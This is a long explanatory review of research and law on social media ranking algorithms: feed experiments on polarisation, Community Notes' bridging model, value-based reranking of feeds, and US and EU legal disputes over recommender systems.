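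Part of the apparent conflict also comes from differences in what the studies measured. Most people have felt the same way about the two parties for years, but fewer will have had a settled opinion on a prosecution that was in the news that month. Gauthier's team found that switching the algorithm on changed opinions on current events but not feelings about the parties. The second result agrees with the Facebook experiments. If the team had asked only about the parties, they would have reported that the switch had no political effect.

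Piccardi's result is harder to reconcile with the other experiments' results because it concerns the same feelings that didn't change there. Sample size doesn't explain the difference. The standard deviation of ratings from 0 to 100 can't be more than 50, so a shift of two degrees is at least 0.04 standard deviations, and Nyhan's experiment was large enough to detect about half that. If demoting like-minded sources had warmed people's feelings as much as hiding hostile posts did, Nyhan's experiment would probably have detected it.

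A better explanation is that the Facebook experiments removed very little hostility. Demoting like-minded sources cut uncivil posts from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, or about one fewer a day. The chronological feed nearly halved uncivil posts, but even that could have removed only one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi's extension removed nearly ten in every hundred. The comparison is rough because the definitions of uncivil and hostile posts differ, but the gap is large. Quattrociocchi similarly concluded in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing which side people hear from often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

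Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far of whether the effect extends beyond X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, they changed the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The study had 9,386 participants and kept the changes in place for up to six months. All five alternative rankings promoted constructive or informative posts, and one also demoted toxic ones. On average, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees.

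This weakly supports the idea that tone and content matter. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, and support for political violence was not among them. The effect is also close to the smallest that the 2020 experiments could detect. A slightly smaller study might have found the same 0.027 and reported no effect, so some of the disagreement over whether algorithms polarise people is about whether a very small effect reached statistical significance.

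The platform and the period probably matter as well. In 2020, Facebook showed people mostly friends' posts, with a little politics. It was operating under emergency rules during an election on which almost everyone had made up their mind. X in 2023 and 2024 showed far more politics and many more posts from strangers. Nobody has run the same experiment on both platforms in the same year and reported a full comparison of the effects on attitudes, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the companies' designs.

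### What these experiments can't detect

A feed can affect people who never see it. Suppose a ranking change makes a user angrier, and the user complains about the other party to friends at work. If those friends are in the control group or not on the platform, the experiment will miss the effect on them, and may even count their anger as part of the baseline. The same problem occurs online, as it did in Twitter's experiment, because people with chronological feeds still see posts that friends found in ranked feeds and shared. These experiments also miss any effect on what publishers post.

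In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, written for the Integrity Institute, economist Tom Cunningham argued that the 2020 experiments were too small to test whether social media has polarised Americans. They changed part of each participant's own feed, and the changes had lasted about six weeks on average when participants answered the survey, while Americans have used social media for over a decade. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiments could easily have missed, would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with the 1.1 by which American affective polarisation has grown over 40 years.

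Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of this growth. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest in the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with just as much social media have seen no similar rise. The multiplier of 10 or 20 is a guess, but this evidence doesn't depend on it.

Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed made one user in 1,000 more hostile by two standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.002 standard deviations. None of these experiments could detect a change that small. Yet one in 1,000 of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020 is 231,000 people. Comparing subgroups helps only if researchers know in advance what kind of person to look for.

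Small average effects can also matter in an election. Nyhan's team designed their experiment to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in how people voted, and many elections are decided by smaller margins.

The usual survey questions may miss some real effects. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the ranking had no effect on people's general well-being. The conclusion was that the company should instead ask people about specific experiences, such as whether they had recently seen something that upset them. In another study, people who left Facebook for a month reported different experiences but the same attitudes towards others. Asking about experiences is a better way to detect that a feed has changed, but it can't show that the change affected what people think.

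A platform could get closer to measuring the total effect by assigning whole communities to a new ranking instead of individuals. For example, it could change the feed for everyone in 50 randomly chosen cities for two years and compare them with 50 others. Friends would mostly have the same ranking, and local newspapers and politicians would have a reason to adapt to it. But 100 cities are far fewer independent units than 20,000 separate people, so only fairly large effects would be detectable. National publishers and politicians would also still write for an audience that mostly had the old feed.

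## Can chosen values be built into a feed openly?

Several designers have chosen a value, turned it into a ranking rule and published the rule. Such rules clearly change what people see, but their effects on what people believe are smaller and less consistent. Publishing a value also doesn't settle who should have chosen it.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, which began as Twitter's Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first, Twitter selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so a side with far more raters could approve its own notes. On 28 February 2022, it switched to *bridging-based ranking*, which favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree.

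The new model appears in *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter. It predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. It places people who approve of the same notes near each other on a line that runs from negative to positive. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, multiplying their viewpoints gives a positive number, so the model predicts approval. A note gets credit for helpfulness only when it receives more approval than viewpoints and raters' leniency would predict. Twitter displayed notes with a helpfulness score of at least 0.40.

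Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or 1. Three invented notes would do very differently under the two rules:

| Ratings | Found helpful by | 84% rule | Helpfulness in the model | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 raters at −1 approve, all 10 at 1 disapprove | 90% | Shown | 0.30 | Not shown |
| 70% of each group approve | 70% | Not shown | 0.50 | Shown |
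| All 100 raters at −1 approve, nobody at 1 rates it | 100% | Shown | 0.13 | Not shown |

The first note gets a viewpoint of −0.5. The model then predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for its supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for its opponents, which matches the ratings. For the third note, the ratings can't show whether people approved because the note was good or because it suited them. The software settles this with a penalty on large numbers, which is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoints. It therefore puts most of the approval down to viewpoint. (The same penalty would lower the first two scores somewhat, but not enough to change which note appears.)

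Twitter's engineers chose the penalty and the threshold. They considered it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one, partly because bad notes would damage the company's reputation. They also chose to exclude raters whose early ratings match the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time, and people who have written too many unhelpful notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters, so the model measured agreement only among those who remained.

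### What the notes achieve

Twitter tested the notes on users who did not take part in the programme. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note picked by the bridging approach were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone, compared with 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, though the set of notes was also different.

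Republicans rated bridging's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, compared with three points among Democrats. But Democrats were still more likely to find the notes helpful. In April, nearly 80% of Democrats did, compared with close to half of Republicans.

Notes also affect behaviour. When Twitter randomly hid notes from some users, those who could see them liked and shared the annotated tweets less. Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant reduction in likes or retweets of misleading tweets after the feature expanded. Both results could be true if notes reduce engagement among people who see them, but most people see the post before its note appears.

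The delays support this explanation. Only about 13% of posts that receive a note ever display one, and it appears an average of 26 hours after the post, according to figures cited in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If half of the remaining reposts come in each further six hours, about 95% have happened by 26 hours. But a few very slow notes pull the average up. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), successful notes took an average of 21.7 hours from being written to earn a "helpful" verdict, but the median was 6.2 hours. Notes written later were also less likely to succeed.

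Coverage is poor on subjects where the two sides disagree about the facts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes a search by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, for false claims on X about the November 2026 US midterm elections. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts had no note, including at least four of Musk's. A rule that requires agreement will tend to leave a false claim without a note if one side wants to believe it. Lowering the threshold would add notes to more of these claims, but it would also let through more notes that only one side accepts.

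Meta has copied the model, with similar results. By September 2026, its American programme had more than 1.4 million contributors but had produced about 50,000 notes, or 0.036 per contributor (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). On Instagram, notes covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*).

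A note can also disappear after it has been shown. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes that disappeared were more polarising than those that stayed, and that their scores would have been much higher without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with the notes' supporters. This could be the system correcting a decision made too early, or one side organising to remove a note it dislikes, and the ratings look the same in both cases. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that very active raters have a particular influence on whether a note keeps its status.

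X has tried to increase the supply of notes with AI writers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, examined seven months of data up to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones, though the AI writers may have picked easier posts. The median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both. Most notes of either kind never got enough ratings for a verdict, and adding writers can't fix a shortage of raters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) points out that the six AI writers that dominate the programme belong to X itself. X therefore helps determine which posts get a proposed correction, although volunteers still decide which notes appear.

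### Did the rule change the raters?

Once a note needs approval from both sides, contributors no longer benefit from writing for their own side. Bertani's team compared the eight months before the switch to this rule with the seven months after it, covering 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Before the switch, contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two distinct clusters. These gradually became less distinct afterwards, even among people who had contributed in both periods.

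Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but the negative ratings followed political lines less closely. One possible reason for the increase is that volunteers have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdict. Spotting one flaw in a note is quicker than checking all its sources, so rating notes "not helpful" is the easier way to earn that right.

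The study has no control group, and the programme was growing at the time, so the bridging rule may not have caused these changes. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 of the notes, and those written after the switch scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement as a goal for the feed

Community Notes uses bridging to choose notes. Using it to choose posts is a bigger step, and one experiment has directly compared bridging with engagement for that purpose. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024, published again at a computing conference in 2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the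 hottest July on record. Almost 1,000 other people then rated their views from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and rated their views again.

Each participant got posts chosen by one of five rules:

- Random choice.
- Total engagement, meaning the most votes up or down.
- Personalised engagement, meaning the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- Bridging, meaning the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
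- "Intelligence-based" ranking, which favours posts that the other side upvoted and the participant's own side tended to pass over. It is meant to show people inconvenient facts.

The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and compared how their views had changed. The table shows how often the two alternative rules came out ahead, so 50% would mean no difference:

| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus on opinions | Intelligence-based: more accurate group forecasts |
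|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% |
| The other alternative rule | 33% | 57% |

Bridging produced more consensus than ranking by personalised engagement, but less than picking posts at random. The way bridging was defined may partly explain this. A post with five upvotes from each side has a more even ratio than one with 100 and 80, so the rule could select posts that hardly anyone liked. Community Notes avoids this problem by requiring high approval as well as broad approval.

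Participants gave feeds ranked by personalised engagement the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful, but ended up with less consensus and less accurate views than under any other rule. Total engagement led to much more accurate views than the intelligence-based rule, but participants found its posts the least civil. A designer who wanted both accuracy and civility would have had to trade some of one for the other.

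These comparisons rest on very few posts. Except in the random condition, everyone with the same politics who was assigned the same rule read the same three posts on a topic, so one persuasive post could have determined the result. The effects also varied a lot between topics. The experiment provides good evidence that the choice of posts can change opinions in the short term, but little evidence about which rule would work best on a platform with millions of posts.

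### Scoring posts for values

A language model can score posts for a quality that clicks don't measure. Researchers give the model a definition from social science as instructions, then rank posts by its scores. Piccardi's experiment on X did this with a list of antidemocratic attitudes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work that also demoted posts expressing such attitudes and found no measurable loss of engagement.

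In those studies, the researchers chose the values. Jahanbakhsh's team let users choose from the 19 basic values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include caring, tradition, achievement and power. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and users gave each value a weight from −1 to 1:

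score = Σ (user's weight for the value × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A nurse's message of thanks to colleagues, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 5 + 1 = 6. A founder's boast about crushing a rival, rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, scores 3 − 4 = −1. A photo of a parked car expresses no values and scores 0, so it ranks between them.

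The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. They showed participants two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In the first study, 141 people looked for a single value that mattered to them and picked the right feed 76.1% of the time. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but 47.1%, no better than chance, for avoiding upset to others.

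In the second study, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Later, those who had moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one and 50% for guessing. The effects of several values at once are therefore hard to recognise in a feed, which matters if people are supposed to notice when a platform ignores their settings. Some participants who could move all 19 sliders complained of too much choice, while some who were limited to five wanted more.

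Most people's settings loosely resembled their answers to a separate questionnaire about their values. X's own feeds most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty. The feeds users designed gave a much larger boost to concern for other people than to status or wealth.

Recognising a feed doesn't mean preferring it. Each participant used the system in only one session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their settings for a month or gone back to X's order. Choosing caring on a slider is easy, and some participants may have done it partly because it looks good to others.

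The scoring model can also make mistakes. Its scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while individual people's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07, so by this test the model did slightly better than a typical person. But the test treats the average as correct, a weakness that also affects toxicity labels. Language models may also favour Western values, and this one, like Perspective, didn't account for who wrote a post.

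The scale favours some posts over others. A post that attacks tolerance gets 0 for tolerance, the same as a recipe, so a user who asks for more tolerance won't push intolerant posts below neutral ones. A post that expresses several values can add up points for each, while a plain weather report gets none. In the study, all 19 values became stronger on average after reranking, so people who want a feed that reflects their values may also get more preaching.

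### Feeds that users and communities choose

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users subscribe to different ranking algorithms and moderation services, and outside tools such as Graze let them build their own. On Mastodon, users join a server that sets its own rules. With these options, no single ranking has to suit everyone, but people may not choose feeds that are good for them.

Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago compared feeds on Bluesky. A diversified feed and a chronological one both reduced people's exposure to contentious material compared with an engagement-based feed, and people still enjoyed using them, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). This supports offering such feeds, though Bluesky's users may be unusually willing to try alternatives to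 engagement-based feeds.

Another option is to mix in random posts, as in the earlier example of a feed with two subjects. *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, from ROC HCI, a research group in Rochester, New York, describes experiments in which people's beliefs moved towards the views they saw repeatedly. Adding randomness weakened this effect and made participants more open to other views. Random selection doesn't directly favour any opinion, but it gives the most space to the people who post most.

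Communities can also choose people instead of values. *Cura* (2023) presents a system in which a community names certain members as curators, and a model predicts which posts they would upvote. The researchers applied six sets of curators to the same posts from a Reddit politics forum, showing a post if the model expected at least half of a set's curators to upvote it. The six feeds had very different content. Members don't have to define "good politics", and they know whose taste they are getting. But the feed also reflects the curators' blind spots, and a member who disagrees with them has to persuade other members or leave.

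### Would people stay?

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* that there is "little value" in an algorithm that enables better discussions if people abandon the platform.

The evidence on this is mixed. Demoting antidemocratic posts did not measurably reduce engagement, and the Bluesky users enjoyed the calmer feeds. But Burton's participants clearly preferred the posts that their own side had upvoted. All of these tests were also small compared with a platform's business. Most academic experiments could not detect a 1% drop in viewing time, even though a drop that size would clearly affect the revenue of a company that sells advertising.

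The benefits are also modest, as affective polarisation barely fell in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Companies are unlikely to change their feeds voluntarily if they expect to lose money for such a small improvement. Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary for this reason, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

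### Who should choose for whom?

Each possible chooser has a different weakness:

| Who chooses | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Community Notes | Reaches everyone by default | Can change the rule to suit itself |
| User | Value sliders, Bluesky's feeds | People consent to their own feed | Few people change settings |
| Community | Cura, Mastodon servers | Fits local standards | Outvoted members must accept it or leave |
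| Public body | Limits on what rankings may do | Can answer to voters | A government could impose its own values |

Companies already choose the values in most people's feeds. In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by volunteers, which changed whose judgement counts. In September 2026, it began testing the same change in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, said notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. Users could write notes, but they had no vote on whether Meta adopted the system.

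Critics of prosocial ranking call it paternalistic because it gives people what somebody else thinks is good for them. Its defenders answer that engagement ranking also imposes a choice. It does, but for a different purpose. A company that predicts clicks is trying to keep its users, while one that hides insults is trying to make them think better of their opponents. People may reasonably want a say in that, even if they approve of the aim. Most of Piccardi's participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so a company could make such a change without its users realising.

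Publishing the rule lets people object to it. Outsiders know about the delays, the disappearing notes and the influence of active raters because X releases the data behind Community Notes. Most demotions have no comparable public record.

Letting users choose the values in their feed is the best response to concerns about paternalism, but people who don't choose still get the platform's default. Users could also create the "value echo chambers" that Epstein worried about. Someone who turns tolerance down and tradition up may soon see little besides traditional content. Milli's reranking by stated preference narrowed feeds in a similar way, by political side.

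The rest of society has a stronger reason to be involved in users' choices about their feeds when those choices affect other people. If a user asks for more posts about nature and fewer about wealth, the choice mostly affects that user. If thousands of users screen out corrections to a false claim about where to vote, other people have to live with the election result.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could let people reduce a value only to a level already found in some users' feeds, such as the lowest tenth, so that nobody could remove tolerance altogether. They also suggest adding posts that express opposing values but that people on both sides appreciate, which would bring bridging into feeds that users otherwise control.

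However, a limit based on other people's feeds makes current habits the standard. If everyone's feed became less tolerant, the minimum would fall too. A fixed minimum would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the number and defend it to people who wanted a different one. Jahanbakhsh's team warns that a government could use the same tools to force its values on a population. A public body could reduce that danger by regulating how platforms choose and disclose their goals while leaving the goals to companies and users. It would then have to accept some feeds that most voters dislike.

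## How does the law treat a platform's ranking choices?

American courts disagree about whether a ranking is the company's own speech. If it is, the government can rarely change it, but people harmed by it may find it easier to sue. The European Union treats ranking mainly as a product whose risks the company must control. China regulates those risks and also requires companies to promote official values.

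### The right to choose what to show

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' freedom to remove posts or show them to fewer people. Supporters of the laws wanted to stop what they saw as censorship of conservatives. NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, argued that the laws violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

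In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print. Texas could not override those choices just because it wanted a different balance of opinions. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) write in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the protection applies even when software does the selecting. The justices didn't strike down the Texas law or the Florida law also before them, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

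The majority analysed only Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out. It set aside algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" (quoted in JD Supra). *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) interprets this to mean that the Court would treat only choices that enforce a platform's own content rules as expression. On that reading, the First Amendment protects X's decision to demote hate speech, but perhaps not the weight it gives to replies.

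### Liable as a speaker

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally shields online services from lawsuits over content provided by others. It doesn't cover what a company itself says.

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its For You page had recommended a video of the challenge. A lower court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reinstated it in August 2024 (ABA Journal, *TikTok algorithm eliminates defense in suit alleging 'Blackout Challenge' led to death*).

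The appeals judges relied on *Moody*, decided eight weeks earlier. In the passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, they reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own speech under the First Amendment, it is under Section 230 too. The suit was about TikTok's recommendation, so TikTok lost its immunity. The judges suggested that TikTok might have kept it if the girl had searched for the video. They didn't decide whether TikTok was responsible for her death.

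The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the two protections as inversely related under this ruling, so a company that wants a speaker's rights has to accept a speaker's liability. But the two laws deal with different questions. A bookshop expresses something by choosing which books to put in its window, even though it didn't write them. Congress could sensibly protect that choice and also shield the shop from lawsuits over what the books contain. In February 2025, another federal appeals court held that Section 230 did cover Facebook's recommendations, in a suit over the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

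McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, supported the result in Anderson's case but not the court's reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024). McBrien argued that Section 230 doesn't bar claims that TikTok's own design caused the death. On this view, a court can hold a company responsible for how it built a feed without first deciding that the feed is speech.

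### A mirror or a message?

California's law on "addictive feeds" (SB 976) covers the kind of algorithm that the Supreme Court left out of its ruling. It bars companies from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour or other information about them, unless a parent consents. Companies must also let parents limit a child's daily time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour. For now, the ban applies only when a company knows the user is a minor. From January 2027, companies will have to assess users' ages.

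Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the law. Meta (2025) said in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers. The companies also argued that their staff make such choices while building the system, for example by deciding that it should maximise engagement.

Judge Edward Davila rejected these arguments in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies' message amounted to "we think you will find this content interesting", but in Davila's view they made no such judgement, because they relied on software to predict what would keep each user engaged. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In an example from the judge, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, a platform shows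 cat videos because its software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. Banning posts about self-harm is different, since somebody has to decide that they are bad.

The companies were right that people choose what the software rewards. If X's feed reflects a user's interests, its engineers decided which ones, for example by making a likely reply count ten times as much as a like.

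But a company can reveal its priorities through a choice without communicating anything to its audience. A carmaker that fits cheaper brakes has put profit ahead of safety, but nobody would call the brakes speech. Davila's ruling is easier to defend if it means that engagement weights are not a message than if it means they contain no values.

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, called the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. The second objection applies whether or not the feed is the company's speech, because a fifteen-year-old who likes astronomy has their own interest in finding videos about it.

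Under the distinction between moderation and prediction, a company's claim to free speech is stronger the more its owner's opinions, rather than users' behaviour alone, determine the ranking. For example, the multiplier that Twitter reportedly applied to Musk's posts looks more like expression than its weight for replies does. A law against favouring one party's posts would therefore probably be harder to defend in court than a limit on engagement ranking, although many people would find partisan ranking more worrying.

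SB 976 restricts ranking based on information about the user, but it would leave many designer values in place. A company could still give every teenager the same feed ranked by total likes, or put its owner's posts first. Meta, however, says the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026).

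Davila's order is preliminary and concerns three companies' feeds for minors. The companies have appealed. Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal because the companies had not shown that obeying it would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its arguments with the appeals court in October, MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

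The companies' position and the two rulings combine the protections in different ways:

| View of a personalised feed | Free-speech protection | Immunity under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' position | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling in Anderson's case | Yes | No |
| Davila's order | No | Not decided |

The Philadelphia court treated TikTok's feed as the company's own expression, while Davila ruled that the same feed is not expression. Lawyers had tended to assume that a company that lost its immunity would gain protection as a speaker. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* points out that Davila's order calls this into question, so companies could end up with neither immunity nor speech protection. They could also end up with immunity alone, because it is easier to argue that a suit over a feed is about other people's videos if the feed contains no message from the company.

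### What lawsuits can show

In May 2022, a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several platforms, alleging that the platforms had designed their services to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use. New York's highest court dismissed the suits 4–3 in November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

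The majority decided the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation instead of Section 230 or free speech. It found that the shooting was not a foreseeable result of the companies' platform designs, because the gunman's decision to kill broke the chain of causation. Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority limited this reasoning to cases where the design harmed someone other than the person suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who provided the fourth vote, had little doubt that a young user could connect a platform's design to their own mental health.

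Even that user would need better evidence than most studies of ranking provide. An experiment can show that a feed slightly raises average anger, but a court has to decide whether the feed harmed one particular person, who may also have had troubles at home or friends who posted the same material. The three dissenting judges thought the Buffalo families had alleged enough for their case to go to trial.

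In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it immunity in lawsuits about social media addiction. In *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that this let 2,400 suits continue in federal court without a ruling on what Section 230 covers. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects that services of every size will have to pay for long lawsuits that they may eventually win.

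Those long lawsuits can also reveal designer values, because a plaintiff whose case survives can demand internal messages, test results and earlier versions of a formula, which outside audits lack. A case dismissed at the start reveals almost nothing. But lawsuits are about harm to particular people, so they are a poor way to learn whether a ranking favours one party or gives small publishers too little space.

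### What Europe requires

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't tell companies what to reward. It has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since August 2023. These companies must:

- explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including why some count for more than others
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests
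- assess whether their systems create risks to such things as elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health, and reduce those risks
- give approved researchers data they need to study the risks.

The explanations don't have to include a formula. A company can tell users that a post's chance of getting replies affects its ranking because replies signal interest, without saying that one reply outweighs ten likes. Users then learn what kind of evidence the company uses, but they can't work out why the post about cyclists in the earlier example ranked above the one about the puppy.

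A feed without profiling still needs some way to choose posts. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it relies on everybody's reactions instead of predicting what one person will like. A platform can make it hard for users to stay on such a feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling that would not automatically switch back to the profiled one. Meta appealed.

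Letting users switch off a ranking algorithm would probably have little effect on politics, since switching off X's algorithm didn't change people's views in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Switching it on did, so a rule about which feed new users get first might matter more.

Researchers could learn more from the right to data, which since October 2025 has let approved researchers request data that isn't public. With a random sample of everything posted on TikTok, for example, they could test whether the Republican skew in its recommendations came from the mix of videos people posted. Companies can ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create security problems. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get even public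 data.

### The cases against TikTok and X

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published its first major findings about TikTok's design in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The findings covered endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time limits. It thought TikTok needed to change its basic design, including its recommender.

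TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion.

In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* addressed the ranking itself. When somebody repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). But repeated viewing doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants more. The Commission's concern was that TikTok hadn't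 properly assessed or limited the effect of showing such videos one after another. It wasn't objecting to any single video, since a sad video may be legal and within TikTok's rules.

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows what the Act can reveal and where it falls short. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok acknowledged the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok rated the risks from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. One safeguard spaces out similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how many in a row TikTok accepts before it puts a user's well-being ahead of its prediction of what they will watch.

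The evidence for the lower rating doesn't show that the safeguard works, either. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the spacing applies to videos that don't break the rules. To show that the spacing works, TikTok would have to count how often people still get a fifth video on the same theme, and compare users with and without the safeguard. It had such a comparison group in 2022, when it withheld a similar protection from some users. The Commission can demand such internal data, and says it used TikTok's internal documents in the February case.

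The November preliminary finding against TikTok was the fifth, but none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides, so the Act's power to change TikTok's ranking is still mostly untested.

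The Commission is also examining X's ranking, separately from the French criminal investigation. In January 2025, it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. A year later, it extended the case to cover X's switch to Grok-based ranking. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The EU's case over Google's shopping service relied on competition law instead.

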